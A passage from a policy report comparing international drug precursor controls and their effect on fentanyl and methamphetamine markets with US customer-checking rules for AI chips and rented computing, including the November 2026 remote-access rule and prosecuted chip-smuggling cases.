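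The evidence doesn't quite establish that the controls made the problem worse. Producers might have adopted a higher-yield method anyway once somebody had worked out how to run it at scale, but the controls gave them a strong reason to look for one. The rules on pseudoephedrine medicines were still in place ten years later, but the producers they mainly targeted no longer needed the medicines.

### More chemicals than the lists can hold

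Mishra reports INCB figures on lawful trade showing that pre-export notifications covered more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, about as many as the year before. This count doesn't measure how many diversions the notices prevented, since a trafficker who expects a notification may never place the order.

In the system's best recent result, authorities stopped three tons of a fentanyl precursor in March 2025. International control of that chemical had begun only in December 2024, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). Four months before the seizure, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to give notice of the shipment. The case is good evidence that notification works for listed chemicals, but it also shows how much depends on listing them in time.

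Most of the chemicals that investigators now find are not on the treaty's lists. Governments use a separate INCB platform to tell each other about seizures, thefts and laboratories. In the year to November 2024, they reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 different chemicals. Fewer than 15 per cent of those chemicals, or at most 22, were under international control, according to INCB's *Precursors* (2025). These figures count kinds of chemical, not tons, so the controlled chemicals could still account for a large share of what traffickers use. Even so, the treaty did not require exporters to check customers for most of the substances in those reports.

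Some of the uncontrolled chemicals are ordinary industrial products, and others are designer precursors. INCB also describes "masked" precursors, which are controlled substances disguised by a small chemical change that the buyer later reverses. INCB lists 28 chemicals that have come under international control since 2014, and 22 of them had no known lawful use. Sixteen of those were added together in 2024, in two families of close relatives. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs had previously added such substances one or a few at a time, so manufacturers could switch to a close relative whenever a listing took effect. Controlling a whole family at once removes the easiest substitutes, but not those that are less closely related.

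INCB's other response is a voluntary system, PEN Online Light, which governments have been able to use since 2022 to send notices about chemicals that the treaty does not cover. In 2024 it tracked just over 700 shipments, totalling more than 136,000 tons, while the main system tracked nearly 28,000 shipments of controlled chemicals, totalling 32,000 tons. A few very large industrial consignments probably explain the higher tonnage on PEN Online Light. In its annual report for 2025, INCB (2026) says that the wide availability of dual-use precursors has helped criminal groups to "exploit regulatory gaps and circumvent existing control mechanisms".

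### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl is a much larger test case. American drug deaths fell from about 110,000 in the year to June 2023 to about 72,000 in the year to August 2025, mainly because fewer people died from fentanyl. In January 2026, Vangelov and colleagues, including Reuter and Caulkins, argued in *Science* that a "supply shock" had caused much of the fall. They suggested more tentatively that Chinese action against precursor suppliers might have caused the shock.

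The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) describes the researchers' evidence. Fentanyl seizures and the purity of the fentanyl that the DEA tested both dropped around the time that deaths fell. Mentions of fentanyl shortages on Reddit jumped in mid-2023. Deaths also began to fall in Canada at about the same time. Caulkins found the parallel striking because Canada has very different policies on drug use, but its traffickers also buy precursors from China.

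The timing is a problem for the link to China, because deaths had begun to fall some months before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a crackdown in November 2023. The Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. Keith Humphreys, one of the paper's co-authors, suggested that China may have started before it announced anything. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubted this, because relations were tense in early 2023 and Beijing would have wanted credit for any enforcement. China's embassy says the government closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025. But an employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told reporters that the company could still sell controlled chemicals to customers in Mexico and that it was "not much trouble".

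The most detailed reply to the *Science* paper is *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, September 2026). It rebuilt the purity series from a DEA chart and compared it with deaths in four regions of the United States. Between July 2022 and September 2023 purity doubled, from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen in every region, but they rose only in the West, by 9 per cent, and fell by 15 per cent in the South, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 45 per cent in the Midwest. Over the following year purity fell to 11.2 per cent and deaths fell by 44 to 49 per cent in every region, which looks like much better support for a supply shock than the earlier period provides.

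Dasgupta and colleagues then ran a negative control, repeating the analysis with inflation and consumer sentiment, neither of which could plausibly have caused the outcome. Vangelov's team had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, but deaths correlated more strongly with inflation (0.63) and consumer sentiment (−0.73). Both control correlations changed sign after Dasgupta's team removed the trends that the series shared. Many things rose and fell in the years after the pandemic, so unrelated ones can appear to be related. Reuter and Caulkins had identified the same weakness in the 1989 data, and it is worse here because the supply shock has no fixed starting date to test.

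Changes in the DEA's sampling may also explain some of the rise and fall in purity. In 2023 and 2024 the agency temporarily concentrated on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what people buy on the street.

These are serious objections to the purity series, but they don't rule out a supply shock. Dasgupta and colleagues had only fifteen months of data for the rise and twelve for the fall, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They accept that purity may have fallen in some places. Their statistical test also doesn't cover the reports of shortages or the DEA's statement that many Mexican fentanyl producers were struggling to obtain key precursors. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* also reports falling fentanyl levels in people starting treatment, and those figures don't depend on what the police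 choose to seize.

Rival explanations do not easily account for the size and speed of the fall. In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, Midgette and Reuter (2026) looked at two policies that expanded in early 2023. One made naloxone, which reverses overdoses, available without a prescription, but an early study found that only about 9 per cent of pharmacies stocked it. The other let many more doctors prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, but the number of patients hardly changed. Midgette and Reuter thought that a change in what dealers mixed with fentanyl might have mattered more, because many users took less once they knew that an animal tranquilliser was in the supply. Reuter is defending his own paper here, although he and Midgette conclude that several causes almost certainly combined.

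Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who study long-run overdose trends, have argued that deaths were partly returning to their old path after a pandemic surge. But Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026) found in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* that deaths in 2024 fell well below that path, which a simple return to trend can't explain.

Much of the dispute is about whether deaths from other drugs also fell. Midgette and Reuter report that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed almost flat, which points to a cause within the fentanyl market. Dasgupta and colleagues cite falling deaths from stimulants and other non-opioid drugs, which would point to a broader cause. Many stimulant deaths also involve fentanyl, so the answer depends partly on how researchers classify them. A disruption to the fentanyl supply probably contributed to the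 fall in deaths, but the evidence that Chinese precursor controls caused the disruption is much weaker.

If they did, the effect has lasted unusually long. The Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity, noted that the *Science* paper could not explain why traffickers had not yet found other sources. Fortune (2026) reported that the fall in deaths had slowed by January 2026, and that Reuter and his colleagues thought producers in Mexico and Canada might have found other sources by then.

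An earlier episode followed the more familiar pattern of a temporary drop. American overdose deaths dipped in 2018, soon after China restricted carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid. University of Pittsburgh researchers linked the dip to the restriction, but deaths had returned to their previous course by 2019, according to Medical Xpress (2020). Carfentanil is a finished drug, not a precursor, so the parallel is loose.

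### China's export licences of November 2025

On 10 November 2025, China began requiring export licences for thirteen chemicals shipped to the United States, Mexico or Canada. Exports to other countries remained exempt, according to the announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal* (2025).

The rule covers only three destinations and is probably easy to evade by transshipment, because the announcement requires no licence for a shipment to one of Mexico's southern neighbours. Where the 1988 convention also covers one of the thirteen chemicals, a pre-export notification may still alert the country named on the papers. For the other chemicals, the licence requirement mainly stops exporters who declare the true destination.

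The measure is also part of a trade deal. On the same day, China suspended several retaliatory measures against American companies, after the United States paused an investigation into Chinese shipbuilding. Cooperation on fentanyl has often collapsed when relations between the two countries worsened, so the licences may last only as long as the deal does. It is too early to tell whether the licences have reduced the supply of precursors in North America.

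### Displacement or delay

Critics of precursor control think this pattern repeats. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that suppliers in India, Myanmar and elsewhere will replace Chinese ones, and that producers may turn to nitazenes, a family of opioids made from entirely different precursors. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* adds that supply disruptions usually create new harms, such as more dangerous mixtures and harsher policing, that cancel out or exceed the gains.

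Reuter responded, in comments to Filter, by citing Australia's heroin shortage of 2000. Methamphetamine use rose soon afterwards, but he was confident that a fair analysis would find substantial benefits overall, at least until a few years ago. Both sides expect traffickers to adapt, but they disagree about how long that takes and whether the resulting market is worse than the one before.

The methamphetamine record supports the critics on the second question. The drug ended up purer and more plentiful than before the controls, though nobody can prove that the controls were responsible. The fentanyl figures give Reuter's side a strong argument on the first question if the supply explanation is even partly right. Yearly deaths fell by about 38,000 between mid-2023 and mid-2025. If precursor controls caused a tenth of that fall, they were preventing nearly 4,000 deaths a year by the end of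 the period, and those lives would still have been saved even if supply later recovered.

How long a shortage lasts seems to depend on how many alternatives buyers have and how quickly they can reach them. In 1995 the price of methamphetamine recovered in four months. An AI developer short of advanced chips would probably look for another country or seller, since it could not easily switch to a different input. It would also find a shortage of a few months harder to wait out than a trafficker would.

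None of these studies measured the burden that controls place on companies and patients. In 2003 Reuter and Caulkins warned that companies might still bear the burden of a rule, and patients might still go without convenient medicines, long after traffickers had adapted to it. A rule that was worthwhile at first may therefore stop being so, yet the lists of controlled chemicals keep growing. Of the 51 chemicals now under international control, 23 were listed before 2014, and companies that deal in them still have to check their customers.

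## What must sellers of AI computing check about their customers?

Chemical companies have been legally required to watch their customers for more than thirty years. The nearest US equivalent for rented AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026 and is much narrower. It is aimed at data centres abroad, which mainly have to find out whether a customer is owned by a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Two earlier proposals would have required checks on many more customers, but neither took effect.

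### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Egan and Heim's know-your-customer (KYC) scheme of October 2023 would have covered large customers of any nationality, because they wanted to show the US government who was developing the most capable models, as well as close gaps in export controls. No agency adopted the scheme as written. But in an executive order on AI that same month, President Biden told the Commerce Department to write similar rules for foreign customers.

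Commerce's January 2024 proposal covered US companies that rent out raw computing, known as infrastructure as a service. Each provider would have had to work out which of its customers were foreign, then collect and verify their names, addresses and means of payment. For a corporate customer, it would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25 per cent of the customer or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and a US provider would have had to stop supplying any reseller that didn't.

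The proposal would also have required providers to tell Commerce about any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The executive order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a single large cluster, roughly three times what ten thousand fast chips would do in 90 days.

The two parts of the proposal rested on different executive orders. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The training reports came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation removed the legal basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule under the 2021 order, so the power to require identity checks may still exist but be unused.

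### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS also considered that a company exported nothing when it ran a program on a US server and let foreigners use it from abroad, provided they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

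This is a reasonable reading of the law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and a customer who sends data to a distant chip and gets results back never receives the item. But this reading left an odd gap once the United States began restricting AI chips, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in another country.

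BIS closed part of the gap in November 2023 by looking at the buyer's headquarters as well as its address. Since then, according to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' notes, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, even if the chips go somewhere else. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the licence requirement by ordering chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, but it could still rent them from an unrelated Malaysian company.

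In May 2025 BIS warned that sellers might need a licence if they knew that a data centre would train models for such a company and that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few customers would admit to either purpose. BIS returned to the headquarters test in guidance in May 2026, and also said that "bona fide operators of data centers" could keep using chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, noted that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator.

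### Total processing performance

The November 2026 rule measures rented computing by TPP, which BIS already used to decide which chips need a licence. For a single chip the formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI training consists mostly of these operations. The formula doubles MacTOPS because each operation contains a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count both already, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits without doubling it.

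Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Including the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different precision. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most tightly controlled class.

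"Aggregate TPP" is the combined TPP of many chips, so 12 million is about 760 H200s. Aggregate TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold and the one in Biden's order counted total operations. A customer who rents a thousand chips for a year can do about fifty times as much training as one who rents them for a week, but both have the same aggregate TPP.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its press release is titled *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) because, under a presidential order, US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The press release states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs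 China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before.

The rule controls the chips according to what the data centre will do with them, without declaring that renting is exporting. Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 H200s for a data centre in Osaka and expects to rent half of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Before November 2026, the seller could normally have shipped the chips without a licence, because Japan is not a restricted destination and renting them out was not an export.

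Under the new rule, the seller must first consider whether it has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to a covered company. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls BIS's growing emphasis on the full definition the most important trend in enforcement. The Chinese manufacturer in the Unimed case could sell without lying as long as it never asked about its customer's permit. A chip exporter that similarly avoided asking who would use the computing would take a considerable legal risk.

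The next step is to measure the computing power. A thousand H200s come to about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the 12 million threshold. If the Osaka company planned to rent only 500 to the Chinese firm, the total would be 7.9 million and this part of the rule would not apply.

The seller must also check where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A customer counts if either headquarters is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US export-rule category for countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and the rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The Singapore subsidiary counts because its parent is Chinese. Indirect supply counts too, so a reseller between the data centre and the Chinese firm would make no legal difference, though it might make the firm harder to find.

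The seller therefore needs a licence, and BIS decides each application case by case. The seller would not need one if the Chinese firm wanted the chips for a "commercial recommender system", the kind of software that chooses products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed. BIS exempts these systems because it considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Whether the seller needs a licence thus depends on the customer's stated purpose, and a large social media company may well train language models too, as TikTok's owner ByteDance does. A false purpose would be about as hard to disprove as Ye Gon's story about veterinary medicines, since the real and pretended uses run on the same chips.

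A later change of use can also trigger the requirement. If the Osaka company rented only to Japanese firms at first and signed the Chinese customer two years later, it would need a licence at that point, even though it already had the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies to whoever holds the chips, including anyone who had no part in the original sale. The holder also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made machine. US rules often disregard a small proportion of American content in a foreign product, but this one does not.

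The rule differs most from precursor control in how long its duty lasts. The EU's paperwork requirements for a chemical end with whoever takes delivery, while the US duty applies for as long as somebody might rent out the chip. BIS can impose this duty more easily than it can see whether a data centre in another country is meeting it.

Data centres that were already supplying covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", so the immediate threat is to their next order of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments can be contested. An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion might reasonably object to them.

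A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. If the Japanese company had chosen Johor instead of Osaka, its supplier would have needed a licence even to serve Malaysian customers. Chips for companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, as long as someone files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. INCB reacted similarly to the African ephedrine orders, treating a suspicious destination as reason enough to look harder at everyone who ordered from it. But the chip rule gives importing governments no formal way to reply, as they can to a pre-export notification for precursors. Commerce instead threatens countries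 that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

### What counts towards the 12 million

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The test is how the sites operate, so two sites might count together even if they have different owners, or separately even if they share one. Data centres without such links count separately. A customer could therefore split an order by renting 500 H200s from each of three unconnected companies, without any of them reaching the threshold.

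It is less clear whether the rule counts each customer's computing separately or adds together the computing of all covered customers in one data centre. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rented 400 H200s in Osaka, each would have about 6.3 million TPP, and together they would have 12.7 million. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing for "an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country, and in others to computing for "companies". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest, which would make most sense if those customers' use is added together. The law firm also lists how use counts towards the threshold as a key subject for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

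If each customer counts separately, a data centre operator can ignore anyone who rents fewer than about 760 H200s. If customers with the same parent count together, the operator has to know every customer's parent company, because even a small customer could take the total over the limit. Counting them together protects better against a firm that splits its order among subsidiaries, but it is more of a burden on honest operators.

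### Required and implied checks

According to BIS's summary of the rule, data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes checking whether persons in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly own or control the customer. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the summary does not set a percentage of ownership, and it does not list documents that a customer must produce.

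The other checks follow from the licence requirement. An operator needs some kind of identity check, because it can't know where a customer's ultimate parent is without knowing who the customer is. It has to track how many chips each covered customer can use, or it will not notice when the total passes 12 million. It also has to keep checking after the contract begins, because a Chinese company might later buy the customer. Anyone relying on the recommender exemption also needs some evidence of purpose. A bank's KYC check has the same four parts, but an operator mostly has to deduce them from the penalty for getting the answer wrong.

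This kind of duty is flexible, so companies may do more or less than they would with a form to fill in, depending on how careful they are. A careless company won't find out what BIS considers robust until BIS investigates.

The ownership check also differs slightly from the licence test, which depends on where the customer and its parent company have their headquarters. A Singapore company owned by a private investor in Shanghai may have no parent company. Due diligence should identify the investor as the beneficial owner, but it isn't clear that the company would then count as Chinese. An operator would probably treat the discovery as a warning and ask who was really running the business.

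### KYC conditions on chips sold to China

The phrase "Know Your Customer" appears in an earlier rule, which covers some chips that the United States is willing to sell to China. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for advanced chips bound for China or Macau. It now decides case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200.

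An exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample before each shipment leaves. This avoids the failure at Manzanillo, where Mexican customs had Unimed's drums sampled and then released them. However, a laboratory test can only confirm what a chip is, not who will use it.

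Under the KYC conditions, the buyer who takes delivery must use "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely, and the application must describe them. The buyer must also manage and limit the computing it rents to others, for both training and running models. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access, even after the sale. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose ultimate parent companies are based there.

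On paper this goes further than precursor control, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees the names of some end users before it grants a licence. But the list covers the customers a buyer expects at the time of the application, and a cloud company's customers change constantly. The company doing the checking is also usually a Chinese one that makes its money by renting to other Chinese companies, so it has little commercial reason to turn away those barred by American rules. BIS officials say they will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods they consider appropriate, but confirming who uses a server in Shenzhen would be difficult without the owner's help.

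The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, so in principle a company might get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but be refused one for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who has to check | Which customers | Role of purpose |
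|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, October 2023 | Research proposal | US compute providers | Any above a threshold of total operations | Part of judging the risk |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Not in force | US providers and their foreign resellers | All foreign customers | Reports on large training runs |
| Chip rule, January 2026 | In force | Exporters, and buyers in China and Macau | Remote users of the exported chips | Military uses barred |
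| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | Companies with headquarters or a parent in an embargoed country or Macau | Recommender systems exempt |

### Congress and other governments

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 act lets BIS control, so that BIS could regulate the rental itself wherever the chips were. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended, and passed another in January 2026. The Senate does not appear to have approved it. The November rule relies instead on the movement and use of chips, as one would expect from an agency that still lacked the wider power.

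Other bills concern the chips themselves. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, backed a bipartisan bill to protect the existing export controls on AI chips, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). A statute would be harder to reverse than a rule. BIS issued the January and November rules without first seeking public comment, as the 2018 act allows, and a later administration could withdraw them just as quickly.

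Governments elsewhere have mostly focused on goods. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or send through its territory advanced AI chips of US origin. Singapore says it will not tolerate companies using the country to get round other states' export controls, though it does not consider itself legally bound to enforce unilateral ones. Neither policy requires data centres to find out who rents from them. Both governments now have more reason to consider requiring this, because the United States has put their countries on its list of five.

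The EU's AI Act instead puts the duty on the developer. A company must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, because the law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. The compute provider has no duty to ask what its customer is training or to report a customer who fails to notify the Commission. A chemical regulator would find this strange, because it relies on the buyer to declare itself and leaves out the seller, who has the usage records.

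### Customers that nobody has to check

The November rule is aimed at the first of the three evaders, a developer barred by export controls, but it may miss one who rents inside the United States. The licence requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and none of these happens when an American company buys a chip and installs it in Virginia. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", although BIS also uses the words "wherever located", and Stan describes the requirement as covering any data centre anywhere. If the rule doesn't cover chips bought and installed in the United States, a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under it, although the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify the company.

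The rule does not cover a criminal group with no links to an embargoed country. US companies must refuse anyone under Treasury sanctions, so they commonly check customers' names against the sanctions lists. This check catches people who are already on a list and use their own names.

A developer avoiding safety oversight faces even fewer checks. In September 2024 BIS proposed that American developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and that owners of very large clusters report those clusters. That proposal also depended on Biden's order, and BIS never finalised it. An American company can now rent twenty thousand chips from an American provider for three months, and no federal rule requires the provider to ask what the company is training.

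## Have the same disguises appeared in the AI chip trade?

The methods used to divert drug precursors have also appeared in the AI chip trade. If they carry over to computing, they should appear there first, because chips are physical goods shipped across borders, much as ephedrine is. Since late 2025 American prosecutors have described brokers, false end users, shipments through third countries and cargo shipped under invented names. In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 people charged in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Two central figures have pleaded guilty, but many of the details are still allegations.

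The American company Nvidia designed the chips in the cases below. It sells mainly to partners that build the chips into servers, usually eight to a machine, and those partners sell the servers to everyone else. A smuggler can therefore get Nvidia's chips without dealing with Nvidia.

### Replica servers for the inspectors

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as though for that company's own use. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth in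 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the company bought, and prosecutors have not claimed that all of them reached China. Their firmest figure for diversion is at least $510 million worth of servers over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

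Super Micro did check this customer. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), its compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw, a board member, and Chang, the head of the Taiwan office, allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. The compliance staff were asking the right questions, but the people they had to overrule allegedly included these two senior colleagues.

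In August 2025, auditors went to see a buyer's servers and recorded a count of 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the conspirators had filled the buyer's warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. In December the conspirators allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas and their boxes. EconoTimes adds that Sun answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

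At Manzanillo, the laboratory was right about Unimed's drums, and the control failed afterwards. The server inspections failed earlier, because inspectors can't tell a server from a good copy by counting boxes and reading stickers. They could have told them apart by switching on a dozen machines chosen at random, which is equivalent to testing a sample in a laboratory and takes less time.

The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker at work, and the indictment quotes many of the group's messages. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to the scheme. The defendants seem to have known the risk. According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2026), a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about other chip-smuggling arrests in August 2025, and Liaw replied with sobbing-face emojis and carried on.

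Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and in August the company denied that anyone in its current senior management knew of the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did.

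### Operation Gatekeeper

The best-established of the four cases also most resembles the drug trade. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources" and said Hsu's conviction was the first in an AI diversion case, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025).

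The Wire China, a business magazine, reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu bought from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. His first order was 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the chips in North Carolina and took them to New York, and they then flew to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

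This was a domestic sale, so Lenovo needed no export licence to deliver the chips to a Texan customer in North Carolina. The control depended entirely on asking the customer where the chips were going, and the customer lied. Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. But a company with almost no assets had agreed to buy over 7,000 chips for about $160 million. Asking where the money was coming from might have been more effective than asking where the chips were going.

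In January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a second order, for 2,400 chips. This time he named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents intercepted the order's first shipment in Atlanta in February.

The group then began using warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT company in the city, told workers to cover Nvidia's labels with the name "SANDKYAN", which belongs to no real company. They also allege that the network got chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, and that the export papers described the cargo as generic computer parts. According to The Wire China, some papers listed the cargo as "adapters" and the destination as Canada. An export clerk reading these papers would have had no more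 reason to ask for a licence than the Mexican clerk who read the false chemical names on Unimed's declarations.

A tip to BIS in May 2025 about pallets of chips in New Jersey exposed the warehouse operation. An undercover agent went to the warehouse and talked to the workers, and agents then removed the chips. The smugglers assumed that thieves had taken them and offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return. They sent a team to inspect the goods, and cameras recorded the inspectors comparing "SANDKYAN" boards with photographs of Nvidia ones. The smugglers then paid the ransom into a government-controlled account, and agents detained the chips for good when three lorries arrived to collect them.

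Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised that inspection team. He and Gong have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. The identity of the final buyer is less certain. On paper one individual owns Fortune Global, but The Wire China found that its website registration used an email address from Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to the magazine. These findings suggest that Shengda may be the beneficial owner, but no court has ruled on the question.

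### The Thai buyer that nobody could verify

Customer checks worked in a third case. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who ran a technology distributor in Georgia, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English certified that the equipment was not going to China, and he had paid more than $20 million by January 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*.

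During the seller's compliance review, English added two associates to the emails: Matthew Kelly, a consultant in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng, whose company was in Hong Kong. The server maker, probably Super Micro again, noticed that the emails included a company from China but nobody from the supposed Thai buyer. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the chip maker, probably Nvidia, was also suspicious of an order for 232 of the servers. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the money. In April 2024 English tried again with a different Thai company, and that sale failed too.

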